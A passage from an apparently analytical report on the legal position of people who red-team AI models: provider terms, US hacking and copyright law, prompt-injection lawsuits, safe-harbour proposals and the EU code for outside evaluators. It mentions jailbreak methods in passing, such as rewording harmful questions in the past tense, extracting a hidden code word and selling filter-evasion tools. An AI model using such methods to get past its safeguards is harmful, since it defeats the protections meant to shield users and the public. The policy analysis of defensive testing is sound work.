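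That exception could matter a great deal, because anyone who runs fifty thousand jailbreaks does so deliberately. The agreement doesn't define "willful misconduct", and OpenAI could argue that the term covers every deliberate jailbreak. The student would reply that it means intending harm or knowing that harm is likely, and that asking for a code word involves neither. OpenAI kept both the exception and the rule on indirect losses in its April 2026 edition for the US government.

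The promise to cover outsiders' claims, called an indemnity, could cost a tester far more. If a tester gets a model to invent a crime by a real person and publishes the transcript, and that person sues the provider, the tester may have to pay for the provider's lawyers and any judgment. Under Anthropic's terms, this applies if the claim relates to the tester's inputs or to a breach of the usage policy. OpenAI's terms also cover claims related to outputs, so a tester could owe money without having broken any rule.

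Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach, violation of law or willful misconduct. A tester who showed that Claude reproduces a novel could therefore argue that any infringement arose from how Anthropic trained the model.

If a university holds the account, it is the customer and indemnifies the provider, but many public universities in the United States can't lawfully promise to cover unlimited claims. OpenAI removed the customer's indemnity from its US government edition, so it is able to drop the term for a customer that is important enough.

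Arbitration makes it harder to learn what the terms mean, because an arbitrator's decision binds the two sides but sets no precedent and often stays private. OpenAI's terms let it ask a court to stop abuse of its service, while a suspended tester who wants the account back generally has to arbitrate. The tester can still take an individual claim to small claims court. That might suit someone like log4j, who lost about $500 to a mistaken ban, but OpenAI's fees are mostly nonrefundable. Anthropic's terms allow either side to seek an injunction, so a suspended lab could ask a judge to restore its access.

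### Can a provider control text it does not own?

Henderson and Lemley's main argument is about copyright. Copyright generally requires a human author, and a model's replies usually have none. Even if some rights exist, OpenAI and Anthropic transfer theirs to the customer. It is also doubtful that copyright covers the model's parameters, because training software sets them and they serve mainly as instructions for a machine. A provider is therefore unlikely to win a copyright suit against a student who reuses its outputs, and must rely on the contract.

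Federal law may then preempt the contract claim, meaning that it overrides the state law on which the claim depends. The US Copyright Act preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether the claim involves something extra that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying. Preemption also applies to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress deliberately left free.

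Henderson and Lemley rely on two cases in particular. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, didn't own the lyrics but accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the claim because it was in effect an attempt to control copying. In 2024 Judge William Alsup in California rejected a similar claim by X against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts. He wrote that X was trying to build "its own private copyright system" out of contract and tort law.

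A ban on using outputs to train a competing model closely resembles the bans in those cases. The provider doesn't own the text but wants to decide who may copy it and what they may make from it. Henderson and Lemley add that developers defend their own training on other people's writing as fair use, a legal exception to copyright, while their terms deny the same defense to anyone who trains on their models' outputs.

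The best counterargument is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago. It held that an ordinary contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright because, unlike copyright, it binds only those who agree to it. Many courts still follow it. The Genius decision was an unpublished order that doesn't bind later courts, and Alsup's ruling came from a single trial judge. Alsup also said that his case did not involve a negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies. If Google and Anthropic signed an agreement on mutual testing, his reasoning would not do much to help either company escape it.

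A provider can also argue that it is selling access to its computers and may set conditions on that access. Variant is an investment firm that favors distillation as a check on the largest laboratories. Its analysis, *License to Distill*, separates how a distiller gets outputs from how it uses them, because the law treats the two differently. Anthropic's competitive-use clause restricts access, while OpenAI's restricts the use of outputs. Using outputs is closer to copying, so OpenAI's clause is probably easier to challenge.

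The argument gives a student a reasonable defense for training a judge model on Claude's replies. It helps much less with the jailbreak itself, where testers need a defense more, because a rule against bypassing safeguards doesn't control copying. Henderson and Lemley accept that rules on responsible use are more likely to survive a legal challenge, and that there are good reasons to enforce those aimed at fraud or election interference.

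The law that would govern the Boston student's case is unsettled. OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law for American customers, and Henderson and Lemley say only that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, "perhaps" rejects the *ProCD* approach. An arbitrator would probably decide the question first.

### Competition law and European limits

US competition law rarely forces a company to deal with a rival. A court rejected antitrust claims by the data company hiQ, which argued that LinkedIn had to let it collect public profiles. Courts are more suspicious when a company offers access only to customers who promise not to compete. In 2024 a judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed that alleged LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that signed such promises. A developer banned from Claude for building a rival could try the same approach, but would have to show harm to competition as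 a whole, which is difficult while several companies sell similar models.

California also has a statute that voids contracts restraining anyone from a lawful business, but it may not defeat a competitive-use clause. The state's Supreme Court held in 2020 that restraints between businesses are lawful if they are reasonable, and a provider could cite the distillation campaigns to argue that its clause is reasonable.

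European law gives consumers more protection. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. Someone in Dublin who plays the code-word game for fun on a personal ChatGPT account could use this rule to challenge a harsh penalty. The rule probably wouldn't help a paid researcher, because the directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, and Anthropic's commercial terms exclude consumer use.

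The EU also limits bans on reverse engineering. Its 2009 software directive lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works, and it voids contract terms that forbid this. The directive may not protect API customers, because they send requests to a program on the provider's servers and never receive a copy. A researcher with downloaded weights does have a copy, but it is unclear whether a file of parameters counts as a computer program. OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering does not apply where it would be "contrary to applicable law", so a European tester who could show that the directive applies would not be in breach.

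American courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering. Trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, which helps a tester who works out a model's hidden instructions by asking it questions, but a provider would reply that the tester had promised not to do this.

### Is a jailbreak computer hacking?

Someone who breaches a contract normally has to pay damages at worst, but violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, can lead to prison. The CFAA covers people who access a computer without authorization or who "exceed authorized access". A company that lost at least $5,000 in a year can also sue under the law, and the cost of investigating an intrusion can count toward that amount.

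For years, many courts let companies use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against customers who had only broken their terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to search a license plate database that he was allowed to use, though not for that purpose. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law covers entering parts of a system that are closed to the user, not misusing parts that are open.

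On this reading, a student with a paid account who tricks Claude into saying "marmalade" has misused an open system. Henderson and Lemley say it would be "a stretch" to call this hacking, since the student doesn't use a stolen password or break any code. Other scholars have argued that a model's trained refusals might count as a closed gate, so that a jailbreak gives the user access to a forbidden part of the model. That comparison is weak because the student is still sending text to the same model through the same account. But in *Van Buren*, the Court expressly left open whether a contract alone can close a gate.

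Testers face a more serious risk if they keep using a service after a ban. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Reid Southen opened new accounts after Midjourney banned him, and a company could cite the Power Ventures decision against someone who did the same. Appealing a ban is much safer than opening a second account.

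In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a provider can still sue, and a state can prosecute under its own computer crime law.

The policy is also limited to research into security flaws, which is narrower than adversarial testing. A tester who gets an AI agent to reveal a customer's password has found a security flaw. It is much less clear that showing a model ranks women's job applications lower, or encourages self-harm, counts as finding one. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had earlier pressed the department for guidance on AI.

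Providers could also sue under older property law for interference with their servers. In California, this claim requires actual harm to the machines. Alsup first dismissed X's claim, then let an amended version proceed in November 2024 because X alleged that mass data collection had caused server failures. Fifty thousand short prompts are unlikely to cause such failures.

### Section 1201 and the request for an exemption

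Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. It separately forbids making and selling tools to do so. Researchers worry about it because a company can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act without proving any loss. A thousand successful jailbreaks could therefore lead to claims of between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

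A provider could use section 1201 against a jailbreak only if the safeguard controlled access to a copyrighted work. It might argue that the model has memorized parts of novels and that its refusals block access to them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would succeed. A refusal that disappears when the question is put in the past tense hardly resembles a lock that needs a key. The provider would also have to tell a court that its model contains copyrighted books, which is what authors suing AI companies are trying to prove.

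A December 2025 ruling supports a narrow reading of the law against circumvention. The publisher Ziff Davis had complained that OpenAI ignored robots.txt, a file listing the pages of a website that automated programs should leave alone. According to Sookman (2025), Judge Sidney Stein held that ignoring such a file does not violate that law. A usage policy is similar because it prohibits certain uses without blocking them. The ruling is less helpful where a classifier blocks requests.

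The Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201 every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one covering research on AI models, and the Justice Department supported an exemption. The Office recommended against it. As Henderson and Lemley explain, the Office thought researchers didn't need an exemption because bypassing a model's guardrails, or avoiding them through fine-tuning, isn't circumvention.

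This refusal was in some ways good news for testers, but an exemption would have protected them better, because a court may find the Office's opinion persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. An existing exemption for security research gives limited help. It covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, but it covers other people's computers only with the owner's or operator's permission, so someone testing Claude over the internet would need Anthropic's permission to use it.

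Anyone requesting an exemption in the 2026 to 2027 round will have to address the Copyright Office's reasoning. A stronger request would focus on measures that more clearly control access, such as account checks and external filters, and show that fear of section 1201 itself had stopped particular studies. If researchers were instead deterred by the threat of losing their accounts, an exemption would not remove that threat.

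### The lawsuits so far

The known cases involve competitors or people accused of using stolen credentials.

| Dispute | Alleged conduct | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical | Stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections, used to build a rival product | Dropped in October 2025, but OpenEvidence may refile |
| OpenEvidence v. Veracity Health | Improper access to a medical AI product, in breach of its terms | Settlement reached in October 2025 |
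| OpenEvidence v. Doximity | Similar accusations, including an attempt to obtain source code | Still contested in November 2025 |
| Microsoft v. sellers of a bypass tool | Stolen customer keys and software that got around image filters | Preliminary injunction; four people named in February 2025 |
| Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts | Public accusation in February 2026 |

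OpenEvidence runs an AI service that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a competitor, and Louis Mullie. It alleged that they had used prompt injection to extract trade secrets and build a "copycat" product. OpenEvidence brought almost every claim discussed here, including computer fraud, circumvention under section 1201, breach of contract and unfair competition.

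Pathway Medical argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret and that the CFAA doesn't apply to a website open to the public. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretenses to compare the two products, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. If both companies' accusations were true, each had secretly tested the other's product.

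No judge decided who was right. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway after Doximity, which it was already suing, bought the company, so that it could pursue the same accusations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). A week later, OpenEvidence settled with Veracity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). In the remaining case, Doximity asked the court to dismiss the claims as an attempt to "stifle fair competition". In a further filing in November 2025, two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to defame competitors (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*).

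A ruling in the Doximity case could affect testers outside medicine. OpenEvidence's lead lawyer has called prompt injection one of the "most dangerous forms of cyberattack" on AI systems. If a court held that prompt injection alone breaks the CFAA, the student's code-word game would look much riskier. A narrower ruling based on false credentials would not affect people who used their real credentials.

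Microsoft's case, filed in Virginia in December 2024, has less to do with research. Microsoft accused a group of taking paying customers' API keys, using them to reach OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's cloud, and selling access along with a tool for evading the generator's filters. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group used. A tester who works from their own account and sells nothing has little in common with these defendants, although a company could make some of the same legal claims against someone who publishes a jailbreaking tool.

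When Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, it also accused them of breaching its terms, Fortune (2026) reported. The use of fake accounts would make a lawsuit easier to win than one against a customer using its own name, but a US judgment may be worth little against companies in China. Winning could also hurt the developer, according to Henderson and Lemley. AI companies collect other people's text on a vast scale, sometimes in breach of websites' terms, so a win could strengthen the arguments of publishers who want to sue them.

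No good-faith tester is a defendant in any of these cases, and Henderson and Lemley's review found no earlier suit by a developer over its terms. Court records don't show private arbitrations or lawyers' letters that persuaded someone to stop, but a large number of suits against researchers would probably have been noticed.

The terms can still deter researchers who would win in court. A doctoral student can't easily afford a lawyer to argue about preemption, and a cautious university may refuse to accept an uncapped indemnity for a test of fifty prompts. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) see little promise in better consent procedures. They propose voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable ones, which would give providers a reason to remove clauses they never expect to defend in court.

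## Would voluntary safe harbours solve the problem?

Providers could remove many of these obstacles by promising not to use their terms against honest testers. Security researchers call such a promise a safe harbour. Software companies have offered them for years, usually in a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw and what testers may do to find one. Several proposals made since 2024 would extend safe harbours to AI models.

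### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors asked AI companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows stated rules. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts used for that research. Testers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still close an account.

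The group drafted wording that companies could copy. In the legal safe harbour, the company promises four things:

- It will not bring a claim under section 1201, the copyright rule against circumvention.
- It will treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
- It will waive any terms or usage policies that would prohibit the research, but only for the purpose of that research.
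- If someone else sues the researcher, it will make known that the researcher acted in good faith.

Under the technical safe harbour, the company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts. It may not restrict a study because the results could hurt the company, and it must reinstate accounts that it penalized wrongly. In a summary of the proposal, Longpre and colleagues also list rate limits as a technical obstacle, which would matter to a student who needs to send fifty thousand prompts.

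In return, researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They must also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a test exposes someone's private data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

The definition of good faith comes from the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research. Under it, researchers must design their tests to avoid harming anyone and use the results mainly to promote safety. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition beyond security flaws to any behavior that a usage policy normally forbids people to elicit, so it covers jailbreaks.

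The most important condition proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* is that the company alone should not decide who acted in good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. A company has an interest in that decision when the research embarrasses it or supports a lawsuit. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

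A company's promise can't protect a tester from prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries, whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue their own guidelines for tests that might produce them.

### Vetting before the test and appeals after it

A court can decide long after a test whether the tester deserved legal protection, but a provider has to decide what to do about an account while requests are still arriving, without knowing the sender's intentions. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this, and a company could use both.

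An AI company could let universities, government bodies or nonprofits decide who gets access. Each organization would receive its own API keys, authorize its own researchers and answer for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The group wants the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers, to help select these organizations so that companies don't choose only friendly ones.

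The alternative relies on registration and appeals. Before starting, the student would file a form with their name, API key, university, co-investigators and timeline. The form would also list the forbidden subjects that the study would touch. If a classifier later flagged the account, the company would look for a form. If it found none, it could suspend the account. If it found one, it would check three things:

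1. Does the account belong to a recognized research institution?
2. Do the violations match the subjects and dates on the form?
3. Is there evidence that the student broke the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw too early?

A company that was still worried after the student passed all three checks could suspend the account, but it would have to explain why to the student's supervisor or institution. The student could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applied published criteria and decided within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The company could also ask the head of the department whether the university supported the work.

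This would improve on the current appeals, which have no promised deadline. But a month is a long interruption, especially if the provider changes the model in the meantime. OpenAI closed log4j's account by mistake and restored it in eleven days without any such procedure. Registration would help most if it prevented the suspension.

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. They emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no reply. Cohere already allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks on its API, but testers had to report forbidden outputs immediately and could use them only to document the attack, which would rule out training a judge model on them. In February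 2025, Stanford HAI still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

### Reporting a flaw that several models share

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but a tester who finds it may tell only one company. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) summarizes a plan to fix this, written by 34 authors from 24 organizations. These organizations included Google, Microsoft and HackerOne, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

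The plan begins with a standard report form. The tester names the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. The form also includes tags that help the company decide what to fix first. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the tester should add figures on how often it appears. A student would report that Claude leaked "marmalade" in 90 of 1,000 attempts, which is much more useful to Anthropic than a screenshot of one leak.

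Each provider would publish rules of engagement for testers and promise not to take legal action without evidence that a tester had broken them. Testers would therefore not have to prove their good faith first. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the protection as covering punitive account bans as well as lawsuits.

Providers would also accept anonymous reports. Anonymity helps testers who fear retaliation, but it is hard to combine with account protection, because a provider can't exempt an account from suspension without knowing which account to exempt.

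The most ambitious part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Suppose the student finds that putting a harmful question in the past tense gets past Claude's safeguards. The student would send one report to the center, which would pass it to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. The center could also alert cloud hosts, companies that build apps on the models and government agencies. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay, which the center would set for sensitive cases.

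The center would forward reports, but it couldn't give anyone permission to test. The student would still need Google's agreement to test whether the past-tense trick also works on Gemini, or would have to leave the test to Google. In April 2025, the team was building a prototype website for reports and discussing a trial of the center with possible partners.

### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20. The company introduced a safe harbour for security research in 2022, and its customers can adopt the AI version with or without the earlier one.

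An adopter agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. The adopter also grants a "limited" exemption from restrictive terms of service and agrees to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized research. The announcement does not specify what this support includes, so a researcher should ask whether the adopter would pay for a lawyer or only write a letter.

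HackerOne's guide for customers lists probing a model's behavior, unintended outputs, robustness problems and "safety bypasses" among the activities that the AI version protects. The last of these describes a jailbreak. The guide's full definition of good faith is the one for security research, which closely follows the Justice Department's. Research must aim solely at testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, avoid harm, and serve mainly to make systems or their users safer, so extortion, for example, doesn't qualify.

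HackerOne addresses the problem of sole discretion by saying that a company should not decide by itself that a researcher acted in bad faith. If the two disagree, they should look to common practice in the field. The company also can't retroactively withdraw protection from research that qualified for it. But HackerOne doesn't provide a judge for these disputes, so a researcher and a company that interpret common practice differently could still end up in arbitration.

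As far as public reports show, no developer of a leading AI model has adopted the framework. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer, but this doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside testing, and neither company answered its request for comment. Adopters display a badge on their HackerOne page, so testers can check whether a company has adopted the framework before they start.

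Many programs lack even the older safe harbour. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by the maker of an automated hacking tool, found it in 171 of 590 programs, or 29 percent. The count covers only programs visible to a logged-in researcher and doesn't measure adoption of the AI version. It also found that 131 of the programs banned automated tools. Under such a ban, a tester who ran fifty thousand prompts from a script would break the rules of engagement and could lose the safe harbour's protection.

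A safe harbour can also leave out the research that needs it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They found safe-harbour wording in 67 percent of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and in 18 percent of those that didn't. But the acceptance rate for jailbreak reports was only 27 percent, compared with 90 percent for model extraction. Thirty-six percent of the companies had no public way to report a flaw.

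### Why the attacker's provider has to agree too

HackerOne's framework applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. OpenAI's public bounty likewise leaves third parties' terms in force. Suppose Google adopted the framework for Gemini and Anthropic did not. A student could then attack Gemini with handwritten jailbreaks. If the student used Claude to write the jailbreaks, Google's promise would still cover the attack on Gemini but not the use of Claude, so Anthropic could enforce its rule against circumventing other platforms' guardrails. Google would have to support the student if Anthropic sued, but it couldn't prevent Anthropic from closing the student's account.

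If Anthropic adopted the framework and Google did not, the student could jailbreak Claude but would have no permission to attack Gemini.

The student might not be safe even if both companies adopted the framework, because it protects people who test an adopter's system. In this study the student is testing Gemini and using Claude only as a tool, so Anthropic could argue that its own safe harbour doesn't apply. The wording that Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024 has a similar gap, because it protects investigation into the behavior of "the AI system" and doesn't mention models that help with the investigation. A provider would have to state that its safe harbour also covers using its model as an attacker or judge.

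### Five questions for each proposal

| Question | 2024 proposal | 2025 proposal | HackerOne's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it permit jailbreaking? | Yes | Yes, if the provider's rules of engagement allow it | Yes, on systems within the program's scope |
| Does it protect accounts? | Yes, through "reasonable efforts" and an appeal | Yes, against punitive bans | Not among the announced promises |
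| Does it allow reuse of outputs? | Not expressly | Not among its main recommendations | Depends on the limited exemption from terms |
| Does it permit publication? | Yes, usually after 90 days | Yes, after a delay | Depends on the program's disclosure rules |
| Does it work across providers? | Only if each provider adopts it, and perhaps not for attacker and judge models | It shares reports but not permission to test | No, it covers only the adopter's systems |

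The proposals probably deal poorly with the use of model outputs because they originated in software security. Someone who reports a security flaw in a website has no reason to train a model on what they found, but an AI tester may need to train a judge model to score the replies.

Under the 2024 wording, the company waives any term that would prohibit the research, so the student could argue that the waiver covers the judge because the research can't be done without it. The argument is weaker if the student could have used an existing model as the judge. The waiver also wouldn't cover releasing the judge afterward as a free safety filter, because it applies only for the purpose of the research.

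The 2024 proposal does best overall, and a provider that adopted it in full would solve most problems for someone who tests only that provider's models. HackerOne's framework gives less protection, but a company can adopt it by changing a setting, without first finding universities to vet researchers or people to hear appeals.

### Would attackers pose as researchers?

The most serious objection is that criminals would claim the exemption too. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do rather than what they call themselves. Someone who steals data or hides a flaw to exploit it has broken the rules and can still be sued or banned. They borrow this reasoning from a 2022 proposal by Abdo and colleagues for research on social media.

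That reply is good for lawsuits, since a court can wait for the evidence, but weaker for accounts. If someone gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, they still have the explanation after the account is closed a week later. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons development. Anthropic would take a real risk by promising to leave accounts like these open until someone had investigated.

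Longpre and colleagues also argue that the present rules deter honest researchers from studying flaws but don't stop criminals from exploiting them, because criminals ignore the terms. This is true of the threat of a lawsuit, but an account that stays open despite repeated warnings would be valuable to a criminal. Distillers have already used educational accounts and security research programs as cover, and they could also steal a university's API key.

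Registration makes it easier to deal with users who falsely claim to be researchers. If one in a hundred banned users made that claim, Anthropic would have 114,000 claims to check in six months at its early 2026 rate of bans. At half an hour each, that would take 57,000 hours, or about 60 people working full time for six months. If users had to register before testing, Anthropic could reject most of these claims by checking whether the user had filed a registration form.

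A provider can also protect an account without having its model answer every question. It could leave its biology filters on for a registered student and promise only that blocked requests won't lead to a suspension. The student could still measure how well the filters work. This would be enough for the code-word game or the phishing study, and the provider could require stricter vetting for tests in biology.

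Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse, but they acknowledge that others may disagree and that the question needs more empirical study. Nobody has yet run a large technical safe harbour for AI and counted how many people abused it.

### Who would be left out?

Vetting through universities favors people who work at universities. Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, is a co-author of the 2024 proposal. Its first check involves a recognized research institution, so he would have needed an organization to vouch for him.

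The proposal tries to accommodate such people by including nonprofits such as EleutherAI, an open research group, and asking for international partners. But an organization that is responsible for misuse of its keys has good reason to turn away strangers and risky projects. Longpre and colleagues also admit that companies might accept only a few partners or exclude those that criticize them.

Registration creates a different problem for journalists, because the company can learn from the form what they are investigating. An independent body could hold the forms instead and confirm only that a given API key belonged to an approved study. The company would see the details only if it wanted to suspend the account.

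HackerOne's guide judges good faith by purpose and conduct and doesn't require a university affiliation, which is better for hobbyists. But a provider can more easily include everyone when its promise covers only lawsuits and terms. The more protection it promises against account restrictions, the more it will want to know about the people using those accounts.

### What happens when attacks become public?

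A published jailbreak can help criminals as well as defenders. The usual answer is to report it first and publish later. The 90-day wait before publication comes from software security, where a company can often use the time to write and distribute a fix.

The 90-day wait before disclosure works less well for jailbreaks. Rewording a blocked jailbreak often makes it work again, so it may be as useful to a criminal after the wait as before it. The same jailbreak may also work on models whose developers never received the report. The proposed coordination center would help with this, but developers cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

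Delay also has a downside for the public. A flaw reported on June 9, 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out, would have stayed confidential until September 7. Fable 5.1 also came out in September, so readers would have learned about the flaw just as the model was being replaced. The company could then have replied that the result was out of date.

Testers can often avoid this conflict by publishing failure rates and withholding the prompts, as Maple and colleagues did. Other people then have to trust the figures or apply for access to check them. Withholding the prompts is reasonable when a jailbreak produces weapons instructions, but harder to justify when it only reveals the word "marmalade". In the second case, a provider could let testers publish everything immediately.

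### What a shared exemption would have to say

None of these proposals includes an exemption that several providers would grant jointly. The sketch below is analysis, not a published proposal. It assumes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to let approved researchers use any of their models against any other.

1. Each company permits approved researchers to use its model as target, attacker or judge. It waives its own bypass clause and any rule against attacking other platforms, but only for attacks on the participating companies' models and on open-weight models whose licenses allow it.
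2. Researchers may keep the outputs, share them with co-authors and train judge and attacker models for the study. They may not use the outputs to train a general-purpose model. A separate rule covers the release of safety filters, since these might compete with a provider's own product.
3. One independent body vets the researchers, and every company accepts its decision.
4. A company may pause a registered account in an emergency but has to give a reason and preserve the data. An independent reviewer decides within days whether the account reopens.
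5. Researchers report serious flaws to all the affected companies at once, which starts a single 90-day wait. Only the independent body can extend it, and no company can veto the conclusions.
6. Tests that could produce instructions for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons need separate approval.
7. The exemption overrides the companies' other terms, including the usage policies that apply through cloud services. A company that withdraws has to let approved studies finish.

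The third point would matter most to a student who needs several permissions. If one body approved half of all requests, half of the studies would go ahead, compared with one in eight if each study needed approval from three companies that decided separately at the same rate. But a researcher it rejected would have nowhere else to apply, so the body would need its own appeals process.

The companies would also have to decide whether rival developers qualify for the exemption. The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned in 2026 would have stopped each from keeping the other's data. That rule is sensible for competitors, but academic researchers need to keep their data so that others can check their results. The exemption could therefore require rivals to delete the outputs after scoring them but let independent researchers keep theirs.

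Each company has a reason to let the others go first. If Google signed alone, researchers could publish Gemini's failures while those of Claude and OpenAI's models remained harder to study, and customers might conclude that Gemini was the least safe. The companies could avoid this by agreeing that the exemption takes effect only once all three have signed, but they are under little legal pressure to do so. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour in ten US state bills on advanced AI, even for security research that uses AI as a tool.

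## Should law guarantee access for outside testers?

The European Union has done more than the United States or Britain to protect outside testers, although it relies mainly on a voluntary code. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to do adversarial testing, but they may do it internally. Under the code, they should also give outside testers access.

### What the EU code promises

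The *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits companies to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things after a model's release:

- the most capable version on the market
- that version's written reasoning, if it has any
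- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that developers never trained to refuse

An evaluator could therefore test the model without its protections as well as the finished product, which an ordinary account doesn't allow.

Companies also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The code does not define technical retaliation, but closing or slowing an account would be the obvious example. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

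1. They do not intentionally disrupt the service without permission.
2. They do not intentionally misuse sensitive user data in breach of EU law, and they delete any they come across.
3. They do not intentionally use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
5. They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

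None of the conditions requires evaluators to obey the usage policy. If Anthropic admitted a student as an evaluator, it would break its promise by suspending the student just for jailbreaking Claude.

The disclosure procedure may delay publication by at most 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the danger. A flaw reported on the day Claude Fable 5 came out could have become public around July 21, 2026, instead of September 7 under the usual 90-day wait. Companies also promise not to train their models on evaluators' prompts or the models' replies without permission.

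### Who qualifies as an evaluator

An independent external evaluator is a person or organization that is financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company and reaches conclusions free from its control. Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney banned, would have met that definition without a university's backing. The definition doesn't require evaluators to live in the EU, so the student in Boston could apply too. It also doesn't exclude competitors, since Google's engineers, for example, don't depend on OpenAI.

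But companies choose the evaluators. They must publish their selection criteria, which can be stricter for the version with few safeguards. The promise not to retaliate is most naturally read as covering only the people they admit. A student who opens an ordinary account and starts jailbreaking would probably have no protection, however independent they are. The code also doesn't define an "adequate" number of evaluators, so a company could admit only a few out of hundreds of applicants.

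The access is for studying systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; major cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code-word game would hardly qualify, but the phishing study might if the group could show that a model made large, personalized campaigns much easier. A company can also withhold access if a model is no more dangerous than an earlier one it has assessed.

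A separate commitment requires companies to have qualified outsiders test a model as part of the risk assessment before its release. Companies are exempt if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one, or if they search and find nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in model testing, use secure systems, and agree to protect any confidential information they receive.

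The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the relevant one here. The developers of all four closed models in the phishing study have therefore made the same promise. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed by July 2026.

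Signatories also agree to help users report serious incidents by telling them how to reach the company or the authorities. Mistral's 2025 terms conflict with that commitment because they limit such reports.

### How the EU has enforced it

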